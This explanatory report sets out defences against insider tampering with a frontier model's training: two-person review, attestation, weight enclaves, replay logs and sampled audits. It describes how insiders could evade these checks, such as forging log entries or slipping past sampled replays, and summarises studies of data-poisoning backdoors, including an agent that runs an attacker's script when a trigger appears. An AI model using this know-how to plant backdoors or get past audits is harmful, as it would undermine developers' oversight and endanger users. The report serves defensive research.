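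Heron's developer can't have two people review every change, so it should require two reviewers only for changes to code that can alter the weights, the tests or the approval rules. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and 20 affect such code, ten pairs of reviewers would each have two changes to read. The developer then has to keep dangerous changes from being classified with the other 980. The author of a change, human or AI, shouldn't decide how it is classified. The repository can classify it automatically by the files it touches and the programs that use those files, and two people should approve any change to the list of files and programs that require two reviewers.

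## Controlling code and access on the training cluster

Having two people approve every line of Heron's training program protects the model only if the cluster runs that program and nothing else. This is hard to guarantee because a large training run lasts for weeks, breaks down often and needs engineers to step in at all hours.

### Weeks of failures and restarts

The AI developer Reflection trained Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 6,144 GPUs. GPUs do most of the computing in AI training, and security documents often call them accelerators. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining took 21.9 days and recovered from failures 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median recovery reached its first new training step in 9.7 minutes, but the cluster took longer to return to full speed, so a typical restart lost about an hour. Reflection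 kept two engineers on call throughout, in 24-hour shifts.

Larger runs fail more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a run on about 16,000 GPUs that had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 100,000-GPU job at Meta would fail every 18 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the cluster would train for only eight minutes in every 18. Their method lets healthy groups of machines keep training while a failed group restarts, so machines repeatedly rejoin a live run.

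Most training failures are accidental, so sabotage can be mistaken for one. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, hardware problems caused 78% of interruptions. Another 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where a processor computed a wrong answer without reporting an error. Meta traced these 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. An engineer who sees this will suspect a faulty chip before sabotage.

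Engineers also change training runs in progress. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months, 17.3% of all incidents on the company's training platform. One month-long job had 31 of these restarts.

Network defences usually inspect data as it enters or leaves a data centre, but most training traffic stays inside the cluster. Beam's links between racks could carry 400 gigabits a second for each GPU, or about 2.5 million gigabits a second for the whole run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that such volumes make conventional inspection much less useful. A single bad machine can do a lot of damage because the GPUs combine their results at every step. Wan and colleagues warn that one corrupted result can contaminate the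 update to the whole model. The defender can't inspect everything the machines exchange, so it has to control which machines join the run and what code they execute.

### The systems that manage the cluster

Nobody could run thousands of machines by hand, so developers use several layers of management software.

| System | Normal job | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Chooses which machines run each job | Move Heron's training to machines the intruder controls |
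| Orchestration software | Starts programs and restarts them after failures | Start an altered training program on every machine |
| Repair service | Removes, reboots and readmits faulty machines | Readmit a tampered machine |
| Baseboard management controllers | Small computers inside the servers that control power and firmware | Install altered firmware beneath the operating system |
| Network manager | Configures the links between machines | Redirect or disrupt traffic |

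A single account in this layer can have the power to change the code on every machine. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's controller applied new code and had the job running again in 65 seconds. An intruder who took over such a controller could install malicious code just as quickly.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management layer as Tier-0, a label for the systems that control all the others. Heron's developer should therefore put this layer on its own network and give each program in the table its own row on the access map. It should also divide permissions among these programs, so that the repair service can remove a machine but can't choose what code the machine runs next, and the scheduler can choose machines but can start only signed programs. The developer should install new firmware on a few machines first and require a second person's approval before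 installing it on the rest.

Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for Beam and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important jobs until a failure. This avoids waste, but a spare machine that has just run somebody's experiment could bring malware into the main run. Heron's cluster should restart each spare from a clean, signed copy of its software and check its firmware before letting it join the main run.

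Automatic repair can also hide sabotage. When ByteDance's standard tests find nothing wrong, its software treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. The tests could also find nothing wrong after an insider stops a run by hand, as Tian admitted doing at ByteDance. The system should therefore also check recent logins and commands whenever a job stops without a clear cause.

### Weight Enclaves

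The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides the developer's systems into an outer research network and inner Weight Enclaves. The research network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers develop code there, and AI models run their experiments there.

Weight Enclaves are separate networks within the research network. They hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to the weights, including the systems for training, fine-tuning and serving. Machines in an enclave run only programs that the developer has tested, signed and put on a list of authorised software. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which a person types commands and the computer runs them at once, because they let people run untested, unsigned code.

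Suppose a researcher has an idea for helping Heron learn from long documents. They try it on a small model in the research network, where they can change the code as often as they like. Once it works, they submit the code for review. The build system compiles the approved version, and the signing service signs it before it enters the enclave. If it runs slowly there, the researcher has to go back to the research network and submit a new version, because they can't open a terminal in the enclave and edit the code.

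A developer can meet the rule and still let an intruder's code run. Much AI code is written in Python, which is run by a program called an interpreter. If the developer signs only the interpreter, the enclave will accept any Python script, including an intruder's. The developer therefore has to sign the scripts and settings as well.

### Making accelerators prove what they are running

An intruder who controls a server's operating system can make the server report that it is running approved code when it isn't. Remote attestation avoids this by getting the evidence from the hardware.

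Suppose a replacement server is about to join Heron's run. As it starts, its chips compute hashes of the firmware and software they load. A verification service sends the server a new random number so the server can't reuse an old answer. The chips sign the number and the hashes with keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with its approved list. If everything matches, it releases the keys the server needs to join the run and read the latest checkpoint.

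Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to check one another in this way before exchanging data, without trusting the servers that house them. The accelerators must also reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed and programs without an authorised signature, even if an intruder fully controls the server. The developer should test a sample of new chips before accepting a delivery, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware.

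Current hardware falls short of this. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that, in NVIDIA's design, an intruder who compromises the protected virtual machine on that processor also undermines the GPU's integrity. The draft adds that commercial suppliers' threat models exclude physical attacks. *CloakLM* (2026) notes, for example, that Blackwell controls access to the weights in GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them there, because encryption would slow every calculation too much.

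The other risk the draft covers is composition attacks, in which an intruder combines operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues discuss these as a way to leak data, but intruders could also use them for tampering. For example, a signed program that copies files and a signed program that loads checkpoints could together load the wrong checkpoint. One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, though the draft leaves open whether this is feasible for training.

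NVIDIA says its newer platform, Vera Rubin, is in full production. VentureBeat reports that the platform's NVL72 rack encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, meaning that the hardware protects the whole rack as one unit. This is a real advance for servers that train together, but encrypted links don't by themselves end the GPU's dependence on the main processor or prevent composition attacks.

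A run also needs many racks. At 64 GPUs per rack, Beam's pretraining took 96 racks. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, and mentions a solution for multiple machines. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), which is still a first draft, proposes a format in which one device signs a single statement covering a platform and its components.

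Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether that code is safe, and an attestation report can go out of date. ByteDance's fast updates replace the training code without rebuilding the environment around it, so a report made when the machine started would still describe the old code. Heron's machines should produce a new report after every update.

### Rules for a live run

Heron's developer should freeze the run's code and settings before launch. Reflection's practice is a good start. Reflection puts one person in charge of each launch and sets aside a copy of the code that should stay unchanged during the run. It then builds one software package for every job and tests it at a smaller scale. Heron's developer should add a signed launch record that two people approve. The record should contain hashes of the training program, its settings, the list of datasets and the approved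 firmware. It should also specify which changes engineers may make later without new approval.

Reflection didn't fully keep to its own code freeze. The training job's credentials expired during the run and crashed it. The fix had missed the deadline for the frozen code, so engineers added it while the run was under way. Heron's rules need to allow for such cases.

| Change during the run | Who has to agree |
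|---|---|
| Restart from the latest checkpoint with the same code and settings | Nobody |
| Replace a failed machine with a spare that passes attestation | Nobody |
| Go back to an earlier version of the code approved for this run | One on-call engineer |
| Skip a faulty batch of data, up to a daily limit | One on-call engineer |
| Lower the learning rate to no less than 80% of its launch value | One on-call engineer |
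| Install new code, change the datasets or exceed a limit | Two people |
| Change these rules | Two people who are not on call |

The first two rows cover a large share of failures. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, removing a faulty machine resolved 32.5% of failures and retrying resolved 22.7%. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a smaller, 256-GPU system in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. These restarts introduce no new code or settings, so requiring approval for each one would add little protection.

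The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The limit on changes to it has to be measured from its launch value. If engineers could instead lower the current value by 10% at a time, five cuts would reduce it to 59% of the launch value, and each cut would look routine.

On-call access should start and end with the engineer's shift. It should let engineers give the commands in the table but not log in to machines as administrators. Programs' credentials should also expire quickly. To avoid a crash like Reflection's, the system should renew them well before they expire and keep trying if a renewal fails.

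Reflection's engineers recorded each failure and restart in a shared logbook, which helped later shifts recognise old problems. But a dishonest engineer can leave things out of a logbook. Heron's control system should therefore automatically record every manual command, with the account used, the reason given and a hash of any new code or settings. It should keep these records where nobody on call can edit them. Each morning, someone outside the on-call team can then compare the records with the restarts and ask about anything unexplained.

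### A crash at 3 a.m.

At three in the morning, Heron's training program crashes. The software restarts it from the latest checkpoint, but it crashes again at the same step, so the system wakes the two on-call engineers.

They can't log in to the enclave, so they rely on the error reports and measurements that the machines send out. Good diagnostic software makes this practical for many faults. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang, its tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Here the reports point to a software bug. The program counts the tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, and the total no longer fits in the space reserved for it. Skipping a batch doesn't help, and every earlier version of the code has the same bug.

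One engineer writes a two-line fix. During the day, a specialist in that code and a randomly chosen reviewer would both need to approve it. At night, an emergency rule lets the other on-call engineer approve it in their place, and a 15-minute test on a few machines replaces the full set of tests. That engineer reads the fix on their own device and approves its hash. The build system compiles the program as usual, and the signing service issues a signature that works only for this run and expires after 24 hours. Heron is training again by about 4 a.m.

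The emergency rule applies only to a run that has stopped, and it doesn't allow changes to the datasets, the outside packages or the rules themselves. The other rules stay in force. One engineer can't act alone, the machines reject unsigned code, nobody gets an interactive terminal, and the system logs every command.

Two colluding engineers, or a thief with both engineers' credentials, could still abuse the easier review, and might even cause the crash themselves to get it. The system therefore keeps the last checkpoint from before the fix. The next day, a specialist who was not on duty reads the two lines, confirms that the signed program came from them, and investigates why the run crashed. If the specialist rejects the fix, or nobody reviews it within 24 hours, the run goes back to that checkpoint and loses all progress since then.

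The engineers could instead have waited for the specialist to arrive at nine. On a cluster of Beam's size, six idle hours would waste 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $110,000 at an assumed $3 each. A developer with a run this large should pay a specialist to be on call at night, which should cost far less, and use the emergency rule only when the specialist doesn't answer. The SL5 draft has no emergency exception to its rule on enclave code, though it leaves the developer some discretion over how much testing is appropriate.

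### The cost to research speed

A complete code freeze would slow training. ByteDance's engineers installed improved code during two long runs and raised GPU efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level. Reflection saved up several fixes and installed them for the last fifth of Beam's pretraining steps, which raised the share of time spent on useful steps from 73.2% to 92.3%. The run would have finished three to four days sooner if it had kept the higher rate throughout, although nobody knew all the fixes at the start.

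Review need not delay these changes much. ByteDance already holds non-urgent changes until a failure interrupts the run or, by default, 24 hours pass. Reviewers can read the code during that wait. At roughly one change a day, as in ByteDance's month-long job, each change can get two careful reviews.

Attestation takes up a larger share of training time as clusters grow. If it added a minute to each of Beam's 103 recoveries, it would take up about 0.3% of the run. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that failed every 18 minutes and restarted as a whole, the same minute would cut the training time between failures from eight minutes to seven. Operators of such a cluster should check machines while they do other start-up work, or make only the rejoining group wait for the check.

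Researchers who study the weights directly would be slowed the most, because they would have to work inside the enclave. If testing and signing each change takes ten minutes, someone who tries thirty small changes to a program in a day spends five hours waiting. The developer can reduce the waiting by approving a flexible analysis tool once and letting researchers vary its inputs within set limits. Researchers can also try out ideas on less sensitive models outside the enclave.

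The draft's limits on location could be harder to meet. Each Weight Enclave has to stay in one facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Salpekar and colleagues say a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs will inevitably span several data-centre buildings, and their machines exchange results across buildings at every step. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction may make training across distant sites infeasible. The restriction is meant to prevent theft of the weights, so a developer concerned mainly with tampering could leave it out and still require signed code and attestation at every site.

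## Recording a training run so that it can be checked

Approved code on attested machines can still produce a tampered Heron. An insider might slip an extra batch of text into the run, or overwrite a checkpoint during one of the many restarts. Comparing hashes won't catch this, because the weights keep changing during training and so have no fixed hash to match.

The developer could check for tampering by training Heron a second time, but that would cost as much as the first run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government auditing models this way would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

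Recording every step and later repeating a random sample of them takes less compute than repeating the whole run. This works best if a repeated step produces exactly the same weights as the original, which doesn't happen by default.

### Why identical inputs can give different weights

Computers round after almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common number format. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives zero, because rounding the first sum removes the small number. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself before adding 0.000001 gives 0.000001.

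A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies from run to run.

Engineers can switch on a deterministic mode, which fixes the order of calculations on a given type of GPU. The order still varies between types because they divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same data order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types gave increasingly different results.

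*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. Heron's developer owns plenty of matching GPUs, so determinism may be enough for its own checks. But a flaw in that type of GPU, or malicious firmware installed on all the GPUs, could affect the original run and the replay in the same way.

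### What repeatable training costs

A fixed order makes some processors wait for others. Qiang and colleagues found that determinism can slow the backward pass of attention, a demanding part of training, by up to 37.9%. Their better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. They write that companies increasingly train deterministically anyway, because it helps engineers trace instabilities.

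Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, timed whole training steps and found that deterministic training with a full record took 13% to 50% longer on a model with 7 billion parameters. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts. These were fine-tuning jobs that changed only a small set of added weights, so the results may not hold for pretraining on thousands of GPUs.

Training on a large cluster is also harder to replay because the machines combine their results over the network, normally in an order that depends on how many machines there are, and machines drop out of a long run every few hours. Donaghy and colleagues solved this for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 48 GPUs. They fixed the order of the data and of every sum, whatever the size of the cluster. Anyone can now replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single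 ordinary computer, which works through each GPU's share in turn and adds up the results in the original order.

Training this way on the full cluster was about five times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard training library. To avoid an even larger slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation, which made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

Open-1B shows that cost is the obstacle to reproducing a training run at 1.6 billion parameters, whereas Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible. Nobody has published a result comparable to Open-1B's for a frontier model.

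The difference in cost matters at Heron's scale. On a cluster of Beam's size, 21.9 days of training at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $9.7 million. Xia and colleagues' overheads would add between roughly $1.3 million and $4.8 million, and Gensyn's would add about $40 million. Heron's developer should therefore aim for determinism on its own hardware.

### Building the log one entry at a time

A training step starts from a state, processes a batch of data and produces a new state. Xia and colleagues save a state that includes the weights, the running averages kept by the optimiser (the part of the program that calculates how far to move each weight), the position of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the place reached in the dataset. Leaving out any of these can make a replay diverge from the original run.

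Heron's logger writes one entry for each training step. It records the random seed and hashes of the state before the step, the data batch, the training program and the settings. When the step is finished, the logger adds a hash of the new state, then a hash of the whole previous entry, which links the entries into a chain.

The table shows three entries, with invented two-character codes in place of real hashes and seeds.

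| Entry | Previous entry | State before | Batch | Code | Settings | Seed | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4a | 7c | e1 | 90 | 15 | b2 |
| 2 | d3 | b2 | 08 | e1 | 90 | 15 | 6f |
| 3 | 5e | 6f | c4 | e1 | 90 | 15 | 31 |

Each "state before" has to match the "state after" in the row above. If someone overwrites a checkpoint between steps 2 and 3, a logger that works correctly will record a value other than 6f at the start of entry 3, and a simple program can flag the mismatch.

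Suppose an insider edits the log after the run to hide which data the model saw. They change batch 08 in entry 2 to 1a. The hash of entry 2 is then no longer 5e, so it doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 3. The insider can correct entry 3, but that changes its hash, so they also have to correct every later entry. To make this detectable, the logger sends its latest hash every few minutes to a system that nobody on the training team can edit. The insider can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, so the interval should be short.

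### If an insider controls the logger

The chain protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that they were true to begin with. If the engineer who runs the logger trains Heron on a poisoned batch at step 200,000 but records the hash of the clean batch scheduled for that step, every link in the chain will still be valid.

Anyone who repeats the step with the clean batch will expose the false entry, because the recorded new state came from the poisoned batch and its hash won't match. The engineer could instead record the state that the clean batch would have produced, but that only moves the mismatch to a later entry, because the run continues from the poisoned state. If the chain has to begin with the approved starting weights and end with the finished ones, a false history must contain at least one step whose recorded inputs don't produce its recorded result.

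A corrupted training run may contain only one step that fails when somebody replays it. Xia and colleagues explain that later steps can be correct calculations from an already corrupted state, so they pass.

Both ends of the chain need checking as well. An attacker could prepare tampered weights in advance and present them as the random starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent this by requiring the trainer to generate the starting weights from a seed that depends on the hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the batches, so an attacker can't choose them freely.

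The engineer might also switch the logger off for an hour and blame a crash. The control system should therefore discard any unrecorded steps and restart from the last recorded checkpoint. The people who run the logger shouldn't also run the replays, because they could report matches they never tested.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes moving part of the logging into the chips. At random moments, firmware would pause the chip, copy the portion of the weights in its memory and save a hash of that copy. The developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to that hash. Random timing stops anyone from loading harmless weights just before a snapshot. In one example, Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days, which would give about 600 a day on a cluster of Beam's size.

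Shavit designed this for governments that want to detect large, forbidden training runs, and said it still had unsolved problems. The firmware needs the location of the weights in memory, and someone with physical access may be able to defeat the chip's protections, so inspectors would have to examine chips for damage. For Heron, the snapshots would help to show whether the logged states were on the chips. Heron would still need a replay to detect a true state logged with a false batch.

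### How much the developer has to store

Banerjee and Aarne list what a complete record might contain for every step, including the weights before and after, the optimiser's state, the settings, the seeds and the data. They warn that storing all this would probably create a major bottleneck.

Suppose Heron has one trillion parameters and trains for 500,000 steps. Each parameter might take up 14 bytes: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. One saved state is then 14 terabytes.

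| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 14 terabytes × 500,000 | 7 exabytes |
| Every thousandth state | 14 terabytes × 500 | 7 petabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of every state | 32 bytes × 500,000 | 16 megabytes |

Saving every state would fill 350,000 drives of 20 terabytes each. Saving every thousandth state would fill 350, which a company that can train such a model can afford. The log containing the hashes would take up only 112 megabytes, even with seven 32-byte fields in each entry. The developer also has to keep the training data itself, unchanged and in a known order, because nobody can recover a batch from its hash.

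Computing the hashes is harder than storing them. Gensyn hashed Open-1B's state at every training step, which took about six seconds per step and used 21% of the running time on the full cluster. The hashing ran on CPUs, and Gensyn plans to move it to the GPUs. Xia and colleagues report a hashing overhead below 1%, but they hashed only the small set of weights that their fine-tuning changed.

Heron's developer can avoid most of this overhead. A replay from one saved checkpoint to the next needs only the hashes of those two states. The hashes in between help locate a mismatch, but the developer could record them only every hundred steps, say, and still narrow the search considerably. The log would still record the batch, code and settings for every step.

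### Replaying a sample

The checkpoints divide the run into 500 segments of 1,000 steps. To check a segment, the replay team loads the checkpoint at its start and runs 1,000 steps with the recorded data, code, settings and seeds. It then compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash of the next checkpoint. If training is deterministic and the segment was run as recorded, the two hashes match exactly.

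Replaying 25 of a run's 500 segments, chosen at random, takes about 5% of the computing that the training took. If an insider altered one segment, the team has a 5% chance of finding it. If the insider altered ten, the chance of missing all ten is (475/500) × (474/499) × … × (466/491), or about 60%, so the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

| Segments altered | 25 replayed | 100 replayed | 250 replayed |
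|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing someone who interferes throughout the run, but it is a poor way to find a single well-chosen change. To have a 90% chance of finding one altered segment, the team would have to replay 450 of the 500, which is nearly as much work as repeating the whole run.

To improve the odds of catching tampering, the developer should replay every segment in which engineers installed new code, changed a setting or restarted after an unexplained crash. It should still replay randomly chosen segments, because an insider who knows these rules will try to keep their own segment off the list.

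The team must choose its random segments after the hashes are outside the training team's control, because an insider who knows the choice in advance can behave honestly in only those segments. Xia and colleagues' design uses random numbers from a public source, published after the trainer has committed to the record, so that neither side can influence the draw. Their prototype generates the numbers locally instead.

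The developer can run replays during training. On a run as long as Beam's, 25 replays would be about one a day. Finding tampering early means discarding days of work instead of weeks.

### Using warning signs to choose the sample

Xia and colleagues tested whether unusual measurements could guide which steps to sample. Their system ranks steps by how sharply the prediction error changed and how far the weights moved. It takes 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

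The results depended on the type of tampering. When the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five or ten steps, guided sampling cut audit time by 49% and 67%, compared with purely random sampling that had the same chance of selecting a tampered step. When they skipped five updates, the tampered steps looked ordinary and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

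An insider planting a backdoor would try to make their steps look ordinary, and could falsify the measurements if they controlled the logger. Heron's developer could reasonably use a ranking to pick a few extra segments, but shouldn't remove any from the random draw.

The same researchers also tried a complete audit on a 7-billion-parameter model. They planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false report of the prediction error, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to check and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth because the recorded movement was zero and the replayed movement was about 0.085. The audit stopped there, and the researchers confirmed with separate, targeted checks that replay would also catch the other two faults.

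### Proof-of-learning and the trouble with tolerances

Researchers have been working on replay since at least 2021, when *Proof-of-Learning* proposed that the trainer save checkpoints, data and settings, and that a verifier retrain some of the stretches between checkpoints. This was partly to settle who owns a model, since a thief who copies the weights has no training history to show.

The verifier accepts the record if the distance between the recorded weights and the retrained ones is below a threshold, which allows for honest rounding differences. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observes that several checkpoints may fall within that threshold. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace some recorded data points with others that produce almost the same updates. An insider could use such a forgery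 to hide which data the model was actually trained on.

Saving fewer checkpoints takes less storage but, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), makes the scheme less accurate. Saving one at every step takes a lot of storage even for a small model. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters would need 2.78 gigabytes per step.

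Cesarano and Monperrus still consider statistical comparison a promising direction for runs that nobody can repeat exactly. It would take fewer resources than making the whole run deterministic. But tolerating rounding differences also lets an attacker make small changes undetected, and a small change to the weights may be enough for a backdoor. Exact matching is worth the extra resources if the developer has them.

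### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues check for false training records without repeating most of the training. Their method, proof-of-training-data, relies on a model predicting text it has just seen slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, an advantage that fades with further training. If the record for segment 12 is genuine, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should show a jump in this advantage on the segment's data.

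The verifier measures this on about 1% of the data in each segment. The new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the training, plus the computing needed to retrain any suspicious segments. In tests on GPT-2, the method exposed a record that joined two different training runs, as well as fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two real ones. It could often detect that the trainer had left out some of the declared data. The memory effect also appeared in models with up to one billion parameters.

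Heron's main worry is data that somebody added, which the memory test can't find because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Large additions made the weights move unusually far between two checkpoints, so the verifier could tell which segment to retrain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and that their method doesn't detect inserted backdoors.

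### Replaying on different hardware

Srivastava and colleagues designed a method for an independent auditor to repeat a training run on another type of GPU. It trains with extra precision and then rounds each intermediate result, which removes most hardware differences. But rounding can also enlarge a small difference. If one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. In such close cases, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

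This method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning the small version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor repeats the whole training run rather than checking parts of it.

If the two results differ, the parties compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 500,000 steps, about 19 comparisons would identify the first disputed step. A judge then has to repeat only that step to decide who is right.

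A dishonest trainer could choose some of the rounding decisions to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the auditor had to copy only 20 to 25 decisions per step and the trainer still has to use the agreed data, but they recommend more research on this attack. They also leave training across many machines to future work, so Heron's developer couldn't use the method as it stands.

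### Comparing the schemes

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the data or the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs let a trainer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, but they are still very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 500,000 steps would take about 21 years.

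| Scheme | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Misses small additions of data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus a full second run | Trainer influences some rounding |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the training time | Somebody has to replay every step |
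| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 13% to 50% more training time at 7 billion, plus replays | Sampling can miss isolated changes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | Far too slow for large models |

To make replaying Open-1B manageable, Gensyn divides the work among volunteers, who each check a few steps. Heron's developer can't do that because the model's weights are secret. Open-1B's auditors also have to trust the proprietary Gensyn library that makes its calculations reproducible. Xia and colleagues' design best fits an internal check, but nobody has tested it on pretraining.

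None of these results settles how to check reinforcement learning, which is a large part of Heron's post-training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that proof-of-training-data doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data isn't fully known before training. The model produces much of it during training, through its own attempts at tasks.

An exact log could cover reinforcement learning if it also recorded every attempt and score. The replay team could then confirm that the recorded scores led to the recorded weights. To confirm that Heron made those attempts, the team would have to generate them again, which requires deterministic text generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) draws on research into this by Thinking Machines Lab, SGLang and others. If the grader is another model, the team has to rerun the grader too.

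### When the record itself contains the poison

A successful replay proves that the recorded inputs produce the recorded weights, but not that the inputs were safe. If someone adds poisoned documents to Heron's dataset before the developer hashes it, all 500 segments will replay perfectly, and each replay will reproduce its part of the backdoor. The same is true of a malicious line in the training program that two reviewers missed.

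Xia and colleagues say their audit can't detect poisoned data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't remove a model's biases, but stress that it lets an auditor know exactly which data the model learned from. If Heron's developer later discovers the poisoned documents, it can look up the step at which Heron first trained on them and find the last checkpoint before that step.

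## Protecting training data and the filters that screen it

Replay can't distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones, so Heron's developer has to keep poison out before training starts. It does much of this with filters, programs that read candidate data and reject whatever looks malicious or useless. An outsider has little control over what gets past them.

An insider can study the filters before writing poisoned documents, add the documents to the approved dataset after filtering, or weaken the filters themselves. Insiders can also reach private post-training data, which outsiders can influence only in limited ways. For example, Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who prompt a public model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up, hoping the developer will train on the ratings.

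### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

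The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

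This simple backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without post-training, and didn't test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

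Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, so that a model would refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a more harmful backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all the post-training data clean. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in an innocent request. On 92.7% of test requests with such a path, the largest agent tried to download and run the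 attacker's script at least once in 32 attempts. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents shouldn't be taken as enough for every backdoor, because some have taken far more. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, 2,500 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 1.4% and about 500,000 produced 20%, each in a single run.

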